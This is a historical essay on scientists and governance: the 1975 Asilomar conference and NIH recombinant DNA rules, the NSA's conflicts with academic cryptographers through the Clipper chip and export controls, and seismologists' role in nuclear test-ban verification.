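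In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, joined by a few lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the appeal but now saw no danger, and he interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the legal scholar Alexander Capron recalls the lawyers warning that if the biologists were not careful, "there would be others who would step in", and that they would know and care less about the research. Most participants voted to let research resume under strict rules. Cobb thinks they accepted restrictions because they feared harsher ones from the federal government.

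### Matching precautions to risk

Watson had a point that the risks were hard to measure. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that estimating them would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They proposed to start with strict precautions and change them as knowledge improved. Scientists would rate each experiment as minimal, low, moderate or high risk and choose physical containment to match. In a minimal-risk laboratory, people would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke. In a high-risk one, they would enter through airlocks, handle organisms only in safety cabinets and shower on the way out.

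Physical barriers fail when people are careless, so the conference added biological containment, which meant using bacteria and vectors too weak to multiply outside a laboratory. The participants expected these bacteria and vectors to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" and agreed to share them freely. They also listed experiments that nobody should do for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

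NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of sealed laboratory used for the most dangerous known microbes. They also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 required biologists to weaken the bacteria or the vector until only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

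The precautions for studying a chicken gene in bacteria depended on how much the biologist knew about the DNA being inserted.

| DNA from the bird | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, cut into a mixture of fragments | P3 | EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P2 or P3 | EK2 if P2, EK1 if P3 |
| A copied fragment from the original mixture, after tests have shown it to be harmless | P2 | EK1 |

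The mixture was the riskiest because it might contain a harmful gene that nobody had noticed. Conference participants also worried more about DNA from birds and mammals than from frogs or fish, since it was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people. The biologist would therefore begin in a P3 laboratory, where low air pressure kept air from flowing out, with a weakened strain of *E. coli*. After isolating the gene and showing that it was harmless, the biologist could move to a simpler laboratory and the standard strain. The Asilomar recommendations would have allowed roughly these conditions, P2 and EK1, from the start for a purified harmless fragment, so NIH had added one step of protection.

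Experiments with a mixture of DNA from a monkey required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed yet in January 1977, as Singer noted, so only the few places with a P4 laboratory could do them.

### Why the rules held

The pause had been voluntary, but NIH could withhold grants. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards, state the level of containment and certify that suitable facilities were available. A committee at the applicant's institution inspected the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicant's judgement of the risk. If the reviewers and the applicant could not agree, the case could go to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in October 1974 at the request of Berg's group.

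Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded. Most companies followed them voluntarily, although NIH had no power over research the government did not fund.

The advisory committee also gave scientists a way to get the rules changed. From December 1978, NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and the director then made the final decision. That month NIH added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies. The following year the committee voted to exempt work with K-12 from the guidelines, so the chicken experiment would probably have needed no special precautions.

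In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 appeal, and Allen Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money. Johnson reported that year that many people had come to think the early estimates of risk were exaggerated.

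The scheme looks successful in terms of adoption and compliance, but it is harder to judge by the harm it prevented, which cannot have been great if the danger was small. The rules also became easier to follow as NIH loosened them, so nobody learned whether biologists would have accepted strict containment for decades. The scheme did let research continue cautiously while people found out how dangerous it was.

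### Cambridge and Congress

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the local government did step in. Mayor Vellucci warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory", and at the city council's request Harvard and MIT agreed to halt P3 research while a board of eight citizens studied the question for some months. Many biologists had feared that local politicians would cripple their research, but in February 1977 the council overruled the mayor and let the work resume under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

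Congress had already taken an interest by April 1975, when Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings. He complained that the people at Asilomar had been making public policy and "making it in private", according to the law journal article *Germ line gene editing*. Between 1976 and 1979 members introduced at least twelve bills. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, mainly to override local rules for a limited time, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

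Researchers initially wanted a federal law for the same reason. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they had urged Congress to set uniform national rules, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* described Harvard's lobbying for a clause that would override local rules. In 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter found near-consensus that some kind of law would pass.

Kennedy's bill went much further than the researchers wanted. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account, it would have set up a national commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Six of the eleven commissioners would have come from outside biology. By then, new findings had convinced several of the scientists who first raised the alarm that the work was safe. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*,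 described their intensive campaign against the bill's toughest provisions. Kennedy's bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

The scientists' lobbying probably mattered, but the case for legislation was weakening anyway. The evidence of danger was shrinking, and Congress was divided over how strict a law should be. The NIH guidelines already covered federally funded research, and most companies were following them too. A 1980 bill aimed at private research also failed. If an engineered microbe had made someone ill in 1977, the same scientists would have found it much harder to stop legislation.

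### The case against self-regulation

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who helped to organise the anniversary meeting in 2025, distinguishes three common views of the 1975 conference. Some people admire it as a model of responsibility, others think it disrupted science needlessly, and a third group sees it as an elite's attempt to escape outside control. Capron's and Cobb's accounts give the third view some support, since fear of regulation clearly influenced the participants. But the participants may also have wanted to prevent accidents, and their wish to avoid regulation does not make their precautions useless.

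The science-studies scholar Benjamin Hurlbut has a broader objection. He argued in an anniversary article in *Science* that the conference's real legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation, more than any particular rule. He thinks this approach may win public acquiescence for a while but has produced distrust in the long run. Other fields have copied the conference. AI researchers, for example, drew up a set of principles at Asilomar in 2017. But it is hard to show that self-regulation caused the distrust, because people have had many other reasons to lose confidence in scientists since 1975.

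The conference had a narrow agenda. The participants discussed how to contain experiments, and the organisers left out biological weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with them. The participants hardly discussed who would profit, although researchers from several large companies attended. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied to patent a key technique invented by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the 1974 appeal. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

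Defenders reply that the conference suited its circumstances. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, considers it entirely appropriate that experts met to discuss the dangers when so few people could do the work. Berg said later that early caution may have had much to do with the technology's eventual success. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' efforts with easing public concern, though not immediately, since newspapers printed scare stories after the conference, according to Time. Defenders can also point out that NIH consulted experts in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before it issued the guidelines. This widened the discussion, but only after scientists had settled that most of the research should go ahead. Imperiale now believes that researchers should not be the only people with a say, and he doubts that a meeting like Asilomar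 could happen again now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

Containment also did nothing to stop people who wanted to cause harm. The Soviet Union had recently started its secret biological weapons programme when the conference met, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the 1972 convention already covered it. A ban in the guidelines would not have affected the Soviet programme, because its scientists did not depend on NIH grants.

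### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries went to Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct the omissions of the 1975 conference. They put biological weapons on the programme, along with AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. They also invited social scientists, artists, campaigners, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers.

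The participants soon found that they could not agree on a single statement, or even on one for each theme. They wrote separate documents, which they called "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. Each needed support from only 10 per cent of the participants, about 30 people, and 27 entreaties passed. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, one condemns biological weapons and another proposes a framework for judging the risks of releasing organisms. A third suggests tiers of access to data for biological AI models, based on the containment levels that grew out of the 1975 conference. Two entreaties on using genetic engineering in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals, set out the arguments on each side and express hope for a compromise.

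Participants disagreed about how much the meeting had achieved. Jonathan Silberg, a biologist at Rice, said that some were frustrated not to have got further, but he called it "the first leg of a relay race". Cobb, who took part, thinks it was bound to fall short of its large ambitions, but he does not mind, because the arguments can continue. He was more troubled that people avoided some subjects, including changes to human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Biosafety Now complained in a newsletter, *Spineless again*, that the meeting had agreed about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, but not about dangerous viruses that laboratories already held. ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology in Africa, wanted safety rules to take more account of the benefits that people lose when research slows down.

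The sharpest criticism is of the documents' form. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules, whereas people who sign an entreaty only ask others to act. It reports that Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt, who analysed all 27 entreaties in August 2026, accepted the disagreements between entreaties rather than trying to force a consensus.

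The contrast is fair, but the promise was only part of what worked in 1975. NIH had already appointed its advisory committee and was paying for most of the experiments, and the people making the promise were the ones who would have done them. Many of the entreaties concern matters that governments decide, such as weapons programmes and the release of organisms, so even a pledge from all 300 participants would have bound very few of the people who make those decisions.

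## Academic cryptography and the US government

While American biologists were working out safety rules with NIH, a few dozen mathematicians and computer scientists studying cryptography, the making of codes, came into conflict with the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. The researchers' work required no uranium or sealed laboratory, and a competent programmer could turn one of their papers into software that anyone could copy.

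### Public keys and the NSA's fears

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand. An army can send keys by courier, but a bank cannot easily do so for customers it has never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which avoids this problem. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encode a message to them, and a private key, which decodes it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon produced a practical version, RSA.

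Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988) explains the mathematics. The recipient chooses two prime numbers and publishes their product, *n*, along with another number, *a*. The sender turns the message into numbers, raises each to the power *a*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and *a* can be 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the two primes to work out a private number, in this case 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original number. It is easy to split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody knew a fast way to split the product of two primes of about fifty digits each. The method can also be used to sign messages, because if the sender encodes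 a message with a private key, anyone can decode it with the matching public key and so check who sent it.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) sets out the NSA's reasons for worry. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or notice that their existing codes were weak. Published research might also expose weaknesses in American codes. Some American equipment in use in the early 1980s dated from soon after the Second World War, so the agency could not quickly replace whatever a new paper made unsafe.

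Codebreaking had been very useful to the United States. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984) credits the NSA with deciphering the Soviet negotiating position during the talks that led to the ABM Treaty. If that is right, the arms controllers' best-known success owed something to codebreaking. But American banks and companies were sending a growing amount of valuable data over open lines, and they needed good codes to protect it.

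### The letter and the secrecy orders

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on cryptography. He gave only his home address and did not mention the agency. He warned that the speakers and the institute might be breaking arms export law. The law treated encryption equipment as a munition, and the regulations under it also covered technical information. Officials could treat a talk at an open meeting in New York State as an export because foreigners might hear it. The NSA denied having asked Meyer to write, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own.

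The symposium went ahead, and the government prosecuted nobody. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) reports that Hellman spoke in place of two of his students because he had tenure and could better withstand any trouble.

Patent law gave officials more direct power, since the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asked. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, not to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he did. The order did not specify how long it would last or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell.

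Both sets of inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cases. Davida's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation, which had funded Davida's research, and a senator wrote on behalf of the engineers. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, calling it a "bureaucratic snafu". It withdrew the engineers' order in October, when the NSA said the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived", as Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts.

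The government's own lawyers also doubted that it could use the export rules against researchers. In May 1978 they concluded in an internal Justice Department memorandum that the rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and rarely allow it. The memorandum was not binding, and the rules stayed in place.

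### Voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for a dialogue with universities, but warned that he might seek new legislation if it failed. At his request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA proposed a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain work without a licence. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had not sought security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

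In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would consult the professional societies and decide which subjects it wanted to see manuscripts on. Authors would send it those manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or do what the agency asked.

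Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied to real code systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. He also thought electronic spying on American companies endangered the country more than open research did. His fear of compulsion was reasonable, since the NSA had just asked for a compulsory scheme, but the scheme stayed voluntary.

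Researchers appear to have used the scheme, although Pierce, quoting the journalist James Bamford, wrote that they had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year, and the NSA had raised concerns about only two of them. Landau put the total at more than 500 by January 1988. The agency would then say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had not published work because of an NSA request. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

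The paper-review scheme was still in effect in 1996, but it seems to have lost importance. It had suited a small field in which most researchers knew one another, and the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would escape review as more people joined. Reviewing papers also did little to control commercial products, which became the main subject of dispute.

The NSA also could not count on reviewing foreign research. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a method that Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had devised for proving one's identity without revealing any secret. They had done the work in Israel and had lectured on it there, in Europe and in the United States the previous summer. American colleagues telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government dropped the order. Shamir believed the agency had helped behind the scenes.

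### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The NSA and the FBI feared that such devices would sell widely and make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let investigators with legal authority listen.

Each chip had its own identity number and permanent key. Two government agencies each held half of that key, an arrangement called key escrow. The telephones encrypted each call with a new temporary key, and the chip sent a copy of that key with the call, encrypted with its own permanent key. An investigator who had tapped the line could read the chip's identity number, present it and the legal authorisation to both agencies, and combine their halves of the permanent key. The investigator could then use the permanent key to decrypt the temporary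 key, and use the temporary key to decrypt the conversation.

Nobody had to buy the chip, but the administration hoped that large government orders would make it the standard. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000 of the telephone devices. The government adopted the plan in February 1994, although almost everyone who sent written comments opposed it. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it. That June, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that users could forge the part of the signal that investigators needed, and so use the strong encryption without giving the police access.

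This flaw embarrassed the government, but Monteiro argues that commercial objections did more to defeat the chip, and notes that nobody found a flaw that exposed users' conversations. Software could encrypt data at almost no cost, while Clipper required special hardware from approved suppliers. Foreign customers were unlikely to buy a product whose keys the US government held. The administration tried to get other countries to adopt key escrow, but in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, only France and Britain supported it.

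### The end of most export controls

American companies could still sell strong encryption at home, but they generally could not export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so the US government's own 56-bit civilian standard had about 65,000 times as many possible keys. Companies often did not want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans used.

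Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study the policy. In 1996 the council's committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that US policy was "not adequate" for an information society. Critics had expected little from a committee with many former intelligence and law-enforcement officials, among them a former deputy director of the NSA, but the members' experience made their conclusions hard to dismiss as naive about secrecy.

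In 1995 Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court, in the case now known as *Bernstein v. United States*. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. Pierce had argued in 1984 that the rules were invalid partly because they did not guarantee a prompt hearing before a judge. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with Bernstein, but the court withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

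The government relaxed its export rules before that panel could decide. From January 2000, companies could export most consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries were still prohibited.

### Why the government retreated

Commercial pressure probably mattered most, because the other pressures had existed for years without ending the controls. The Justice Department had raised the constitutional objection in 1978. Researchers had criticised the NSA's policies since the 1970s, and Israelis were doing leading work in the field by 1986. In the 1990s, banks, online shops and software companies came to need strong encryption, and they had the money and allies to lobby for it. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes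 how industry, privacy groups and technologists from across the political spectrum worked together.

Foreign supply strengthened the commercial case against export controls, since a ban on American exports made less sense if buyers could get equivalent products elsewhere. The courts made the old rules risky to defend, but *Bernstein* left no binding appellate ruling. Technical criticism probably did more against key escrow than against export limits, because specialists already knew that those limits kept exported encryption weak by design.

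The government had a serious case. Clipper would have preserved a power that the law already allowed, and officials lost that power when they had a warrant but could not read the evidence. In 2014, after Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default, the FBI's director, James Comey, complained that investigators could not always get evidence "even with lawful authority". After a shooting killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, the FBI went to court to make Apple help it open an attacker's iPhone. It dropped the demand when an outside firm found a way to unlock the phone.

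Officials have had trouble measuring how much encryption hinders investigations. The FBI said it had been unable to open almost 7,800 devices in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had greatly overcounted. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Neumann, Landau and colleagues, argued that the police had gained access to far more data since the 1990s than they had lost. That may be true overall, but a locked phone can still stall an investigation that has no other leads. The effect on intelligence is even harder to judge because the NSA does not disclose which messages it could not read.

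### Whether software can be controlled

Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) calls encryption a cautionary tale. He concludes that the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, probably the ones the government worried about most, got it anyway. Some evidence suggests that American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Weak "export-grade" codes also stayed in technical standards long after the rules changed, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or AI model weights, and to avoid setting national security against economic interests.

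He attributes the NSA's early success to its 1981 agreement with universities, and its later failure to the loss of that agreement. This slightly overstates the agreement's importance. The agreement covered research papers, and the agency wanted to change very few of them. It was no test of whether companies would give up sales.

The evidence that motivated users could not be stopped is stronger, but it comes from software that was unusually hard to control. A programmer could write a version of RSA from the published description, run it on an ordinary computer and post it online. Millions of law-abiding people wanted encryption for good reasons. Software that was very expensive to make, that outsiders could not rebuild from a paper, or that had few honest uses would be easier to restrict, at least until someone leaked it. The NSA kept Skipjack, the cipher inside Clipper, secret while thousands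 of people used it. The agency sealed the cipher in tamper-resistant chips and let only a few outside experts examine it.

Governments can also still pressure the companies that supply most people's software. When British officials ordered Apple to give them access to encrypted backups, Apple challenged the order but withdrew its strongest backup encryption from users in Britain. Anyone there with some technical skill could still encrypt their own files, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their phone.

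## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

In 1949 Fermi and Rabi suggested that instruments could detect violations of a ban on hydrogen bomb tests from a distance. By the mid-1950s many people wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, mainly because of radioactive fallout. An American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric testing continued. Edward Teller replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

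Explosions in the air or the sea spread debris and sound waves that other countries could pick up. But in September 1957 the United States set off a small bomb called Rainier inside a Nevada mountain, and all its radioactive material stayed there. Other countries could detect such a test only by the shaking of the ground, and about ten earthquakes a day shake the ground as strongly as Rainier did. Whether anyone could check a complete ban therefore depended on seismologists, the scientists who study earthquakes. They had to say whether they could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake thousands of kilometres away, and down to what yield, or explosive energy. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Rainier yielded 1.7 kilotons and the Hiroshima bomb about 15.)

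### The Geneva conference of 1958

President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of experts in April 1958. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. He soon agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team, facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

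The two sides disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. The Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was verifiable, while the Soviets assumed that a treaty would follow. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet team included a very senior diplomat, whereas the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

The experts relied on a method called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground drops first. The Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five stations before calling an event an earthquake. On that basis they calculated that a network able to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would need about 650 stations,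 compared with the 100 to 110 the Soviets had proposed.

Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise that both sides accepted. The proposed network would have 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships. The experts expected it to identify at least 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave between 20 and 100 events a year unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit their sites.

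The Soviets conceded a good deal to get an agreed report. Their main concessions, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, were to accept the principle of inspection, occasional flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board, and 15 to 20 posts on that territory, each with 30 or more staff. Many of the American delegates had suspected that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. Scoville concluded that it did not, because the Soviets had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton when the West was ready to accept a less capable one.

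The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### New data and the big hole

The United States held a last series of tests in Nevada, Hardtack II, just before treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. The three nuclear powers soon stopped testing while they talked. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, because of the Hardtack II results, the United States now believed the Geneva network would reach its 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons.

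American seismologists had two reasons for the change. They now thought Rainier's waves had been weaker than first estimated. An explosion of a given yield would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. They also found that background noise often hid the first motion. The evidence was limited, since only two of the eight underground explosions in the series had produced enough data to judge the network, but the experts had previously had data only from Rainier.

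The Soviets refused to discuss the results because the seismometers were not the type specified at Geneva. This was a weak excuse, but they later made the better objection that the Americans had averaged in readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions. The Earth's structure weakens the waves at that distance, so including these readings made the explosions look smaller.

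Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then described a way to cheat on a test ban. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the blast would push evenly on the walls without crushing them. The rock would spring back and much less energy would escape as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A panel led by Lloyd Berkner was less pessimistic and thought a cheating country could probably make an explosion look about a tenth of its real size. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, presented the theory in Geneva, Bethe thought the Soviet scientists were stunned that Americans believed them capable of cheating on such a scale.

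Decoupling was sound in theory but hard to do. In 1962 an American project planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons, but by 1965 it had exceeded its $3.2 million budget without starting to build the cavity. A country doing this in secret would also have to hide the digging. Still, the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* concluded that the "large hole" might conceal explosions from the Geneva network and that the whole system needed another look.

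Some of the more pessimistic estimates later proved badly wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

The experts also misjudged how strongly explosions shook the ground. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The largest yield this allowed depended on a formula relating magnitude, *m*, to yield in kilotons, *Y*.

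| Where and when | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, as American experts estimated around 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, from data available by 1981 | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, from data available by 1992 | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | about 2.5 kilotons |

Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, whereas the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. The proposed magnitude limit would therefore have restricted Soviet tests there much more than American tests in Nevada. In March 1960 the Soviets accepted the limit, provided that both sides also paused smaller tests, but they would not agree to a fixed number of inspections.

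### The partial ban of 1963

The negotiators spent much of the next three years arguing over inspections. The United States first wanted about twenty a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets, who regarded inspectors as potential spies, offered three. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and the United States followed within weeks.

Scientists also tried to help outside the official talks. The Pugwash conferences, which had begun in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name, brought together scientists from both blocs as private individuals. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record earthquakes and explosions without a foreign crew. The Soviet government adopted the idea that autumn and suggested three sites. The Americans were interested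 but still wanted inspections. By early 1963 they thought seven stations might be enough, while the Soviets would accept only three. President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

The Pugwash scientists had given their governments a usable idea that neither government had proposed officially. Scientists could estimate the chance of catching a cheat, but politicians had to decide how high that chance should be, so no seismologist could calculate whether three inspections were enough. Richards and Zavales argue that technical experts had repeatedly been drawn into such political judgements. In early 1958, for instance, a panel under Bethe had weighed the political advantages of a ban, although none of its members was a diplomat or political scientist.

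Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would ratify a complete ban, even if the two sides agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand for a halt to underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The parties set up no control posts or inspections and relied on their own instruments.

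Fallout dropped sharply, but the arms race continued underground. In return for supporting the treaty, the American military chiefs had asked for an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them, about one a week.

The dispute greatly benefited seismology. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure research in the field. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year for new instruments and other improvements, and Congress provided about that much. A network of about 125 standardized stations, most of them abroad, helped geologists establish that the continents move.

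Seismologists also found a better way to identify explosions. They compared the waves that travel deep through the Earth with those that spread along its surface, which explosions produce much less efficiently than earthquakes. When an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. By the late 1960s this method could do what the United States had asked for in 1963. The negotiations would probably have been easier if they had begun ten years later, though agreement would still have been far from certain.

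### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed a way to continue the technical work without waiting for a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists, to design a system for countries to share seismic data. The group did not have to decide whether countries should stop testing or whether the system would be good enough to enforce a ban.

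The group tested its ideas in three global trials. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged brief measurements such as the arrival times of waves. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. In the third, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a single centre. This trial served as a prototype for a treaty's monitoring system.

The limited mandate probably explains why the group survived when talks on a complete ban collapsed around 1980. A government that opposed a ban could send a seismologist without conceding anything, and better earthquake data were useful anyway. But the limited mandate also meant that the group could put little pressure on governments that wanted to keep testing.

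When serious negotiations began in 1994, the diplomats had a detailed design to work from. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the treaty's verification system to the Group of Scientific Experts. According to the Asan Institute, the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman chaired the group from 1982 to 1996, then led the new treaty organisation's working group on verification for ten years. His career fits Haas's idea that experts gain lasting influence by taking posts in international bodies, but he and his colleagues had to wait almost twenty years for governments to want the system.

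### Instruments beside the test sites

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. From 1981 until 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) argues that the accusations came mostly from a poor correction for the difference in rock between the American and Soviet test sites. American officials knew about the problem because the formula used for Nevada had given an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965. Their scientific advisers nevertheless recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests.

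Officials also misused the margin of error. They could measure a Soviet test to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and was equally likely to measure 600 or more, so no government could count on an error in its favour.

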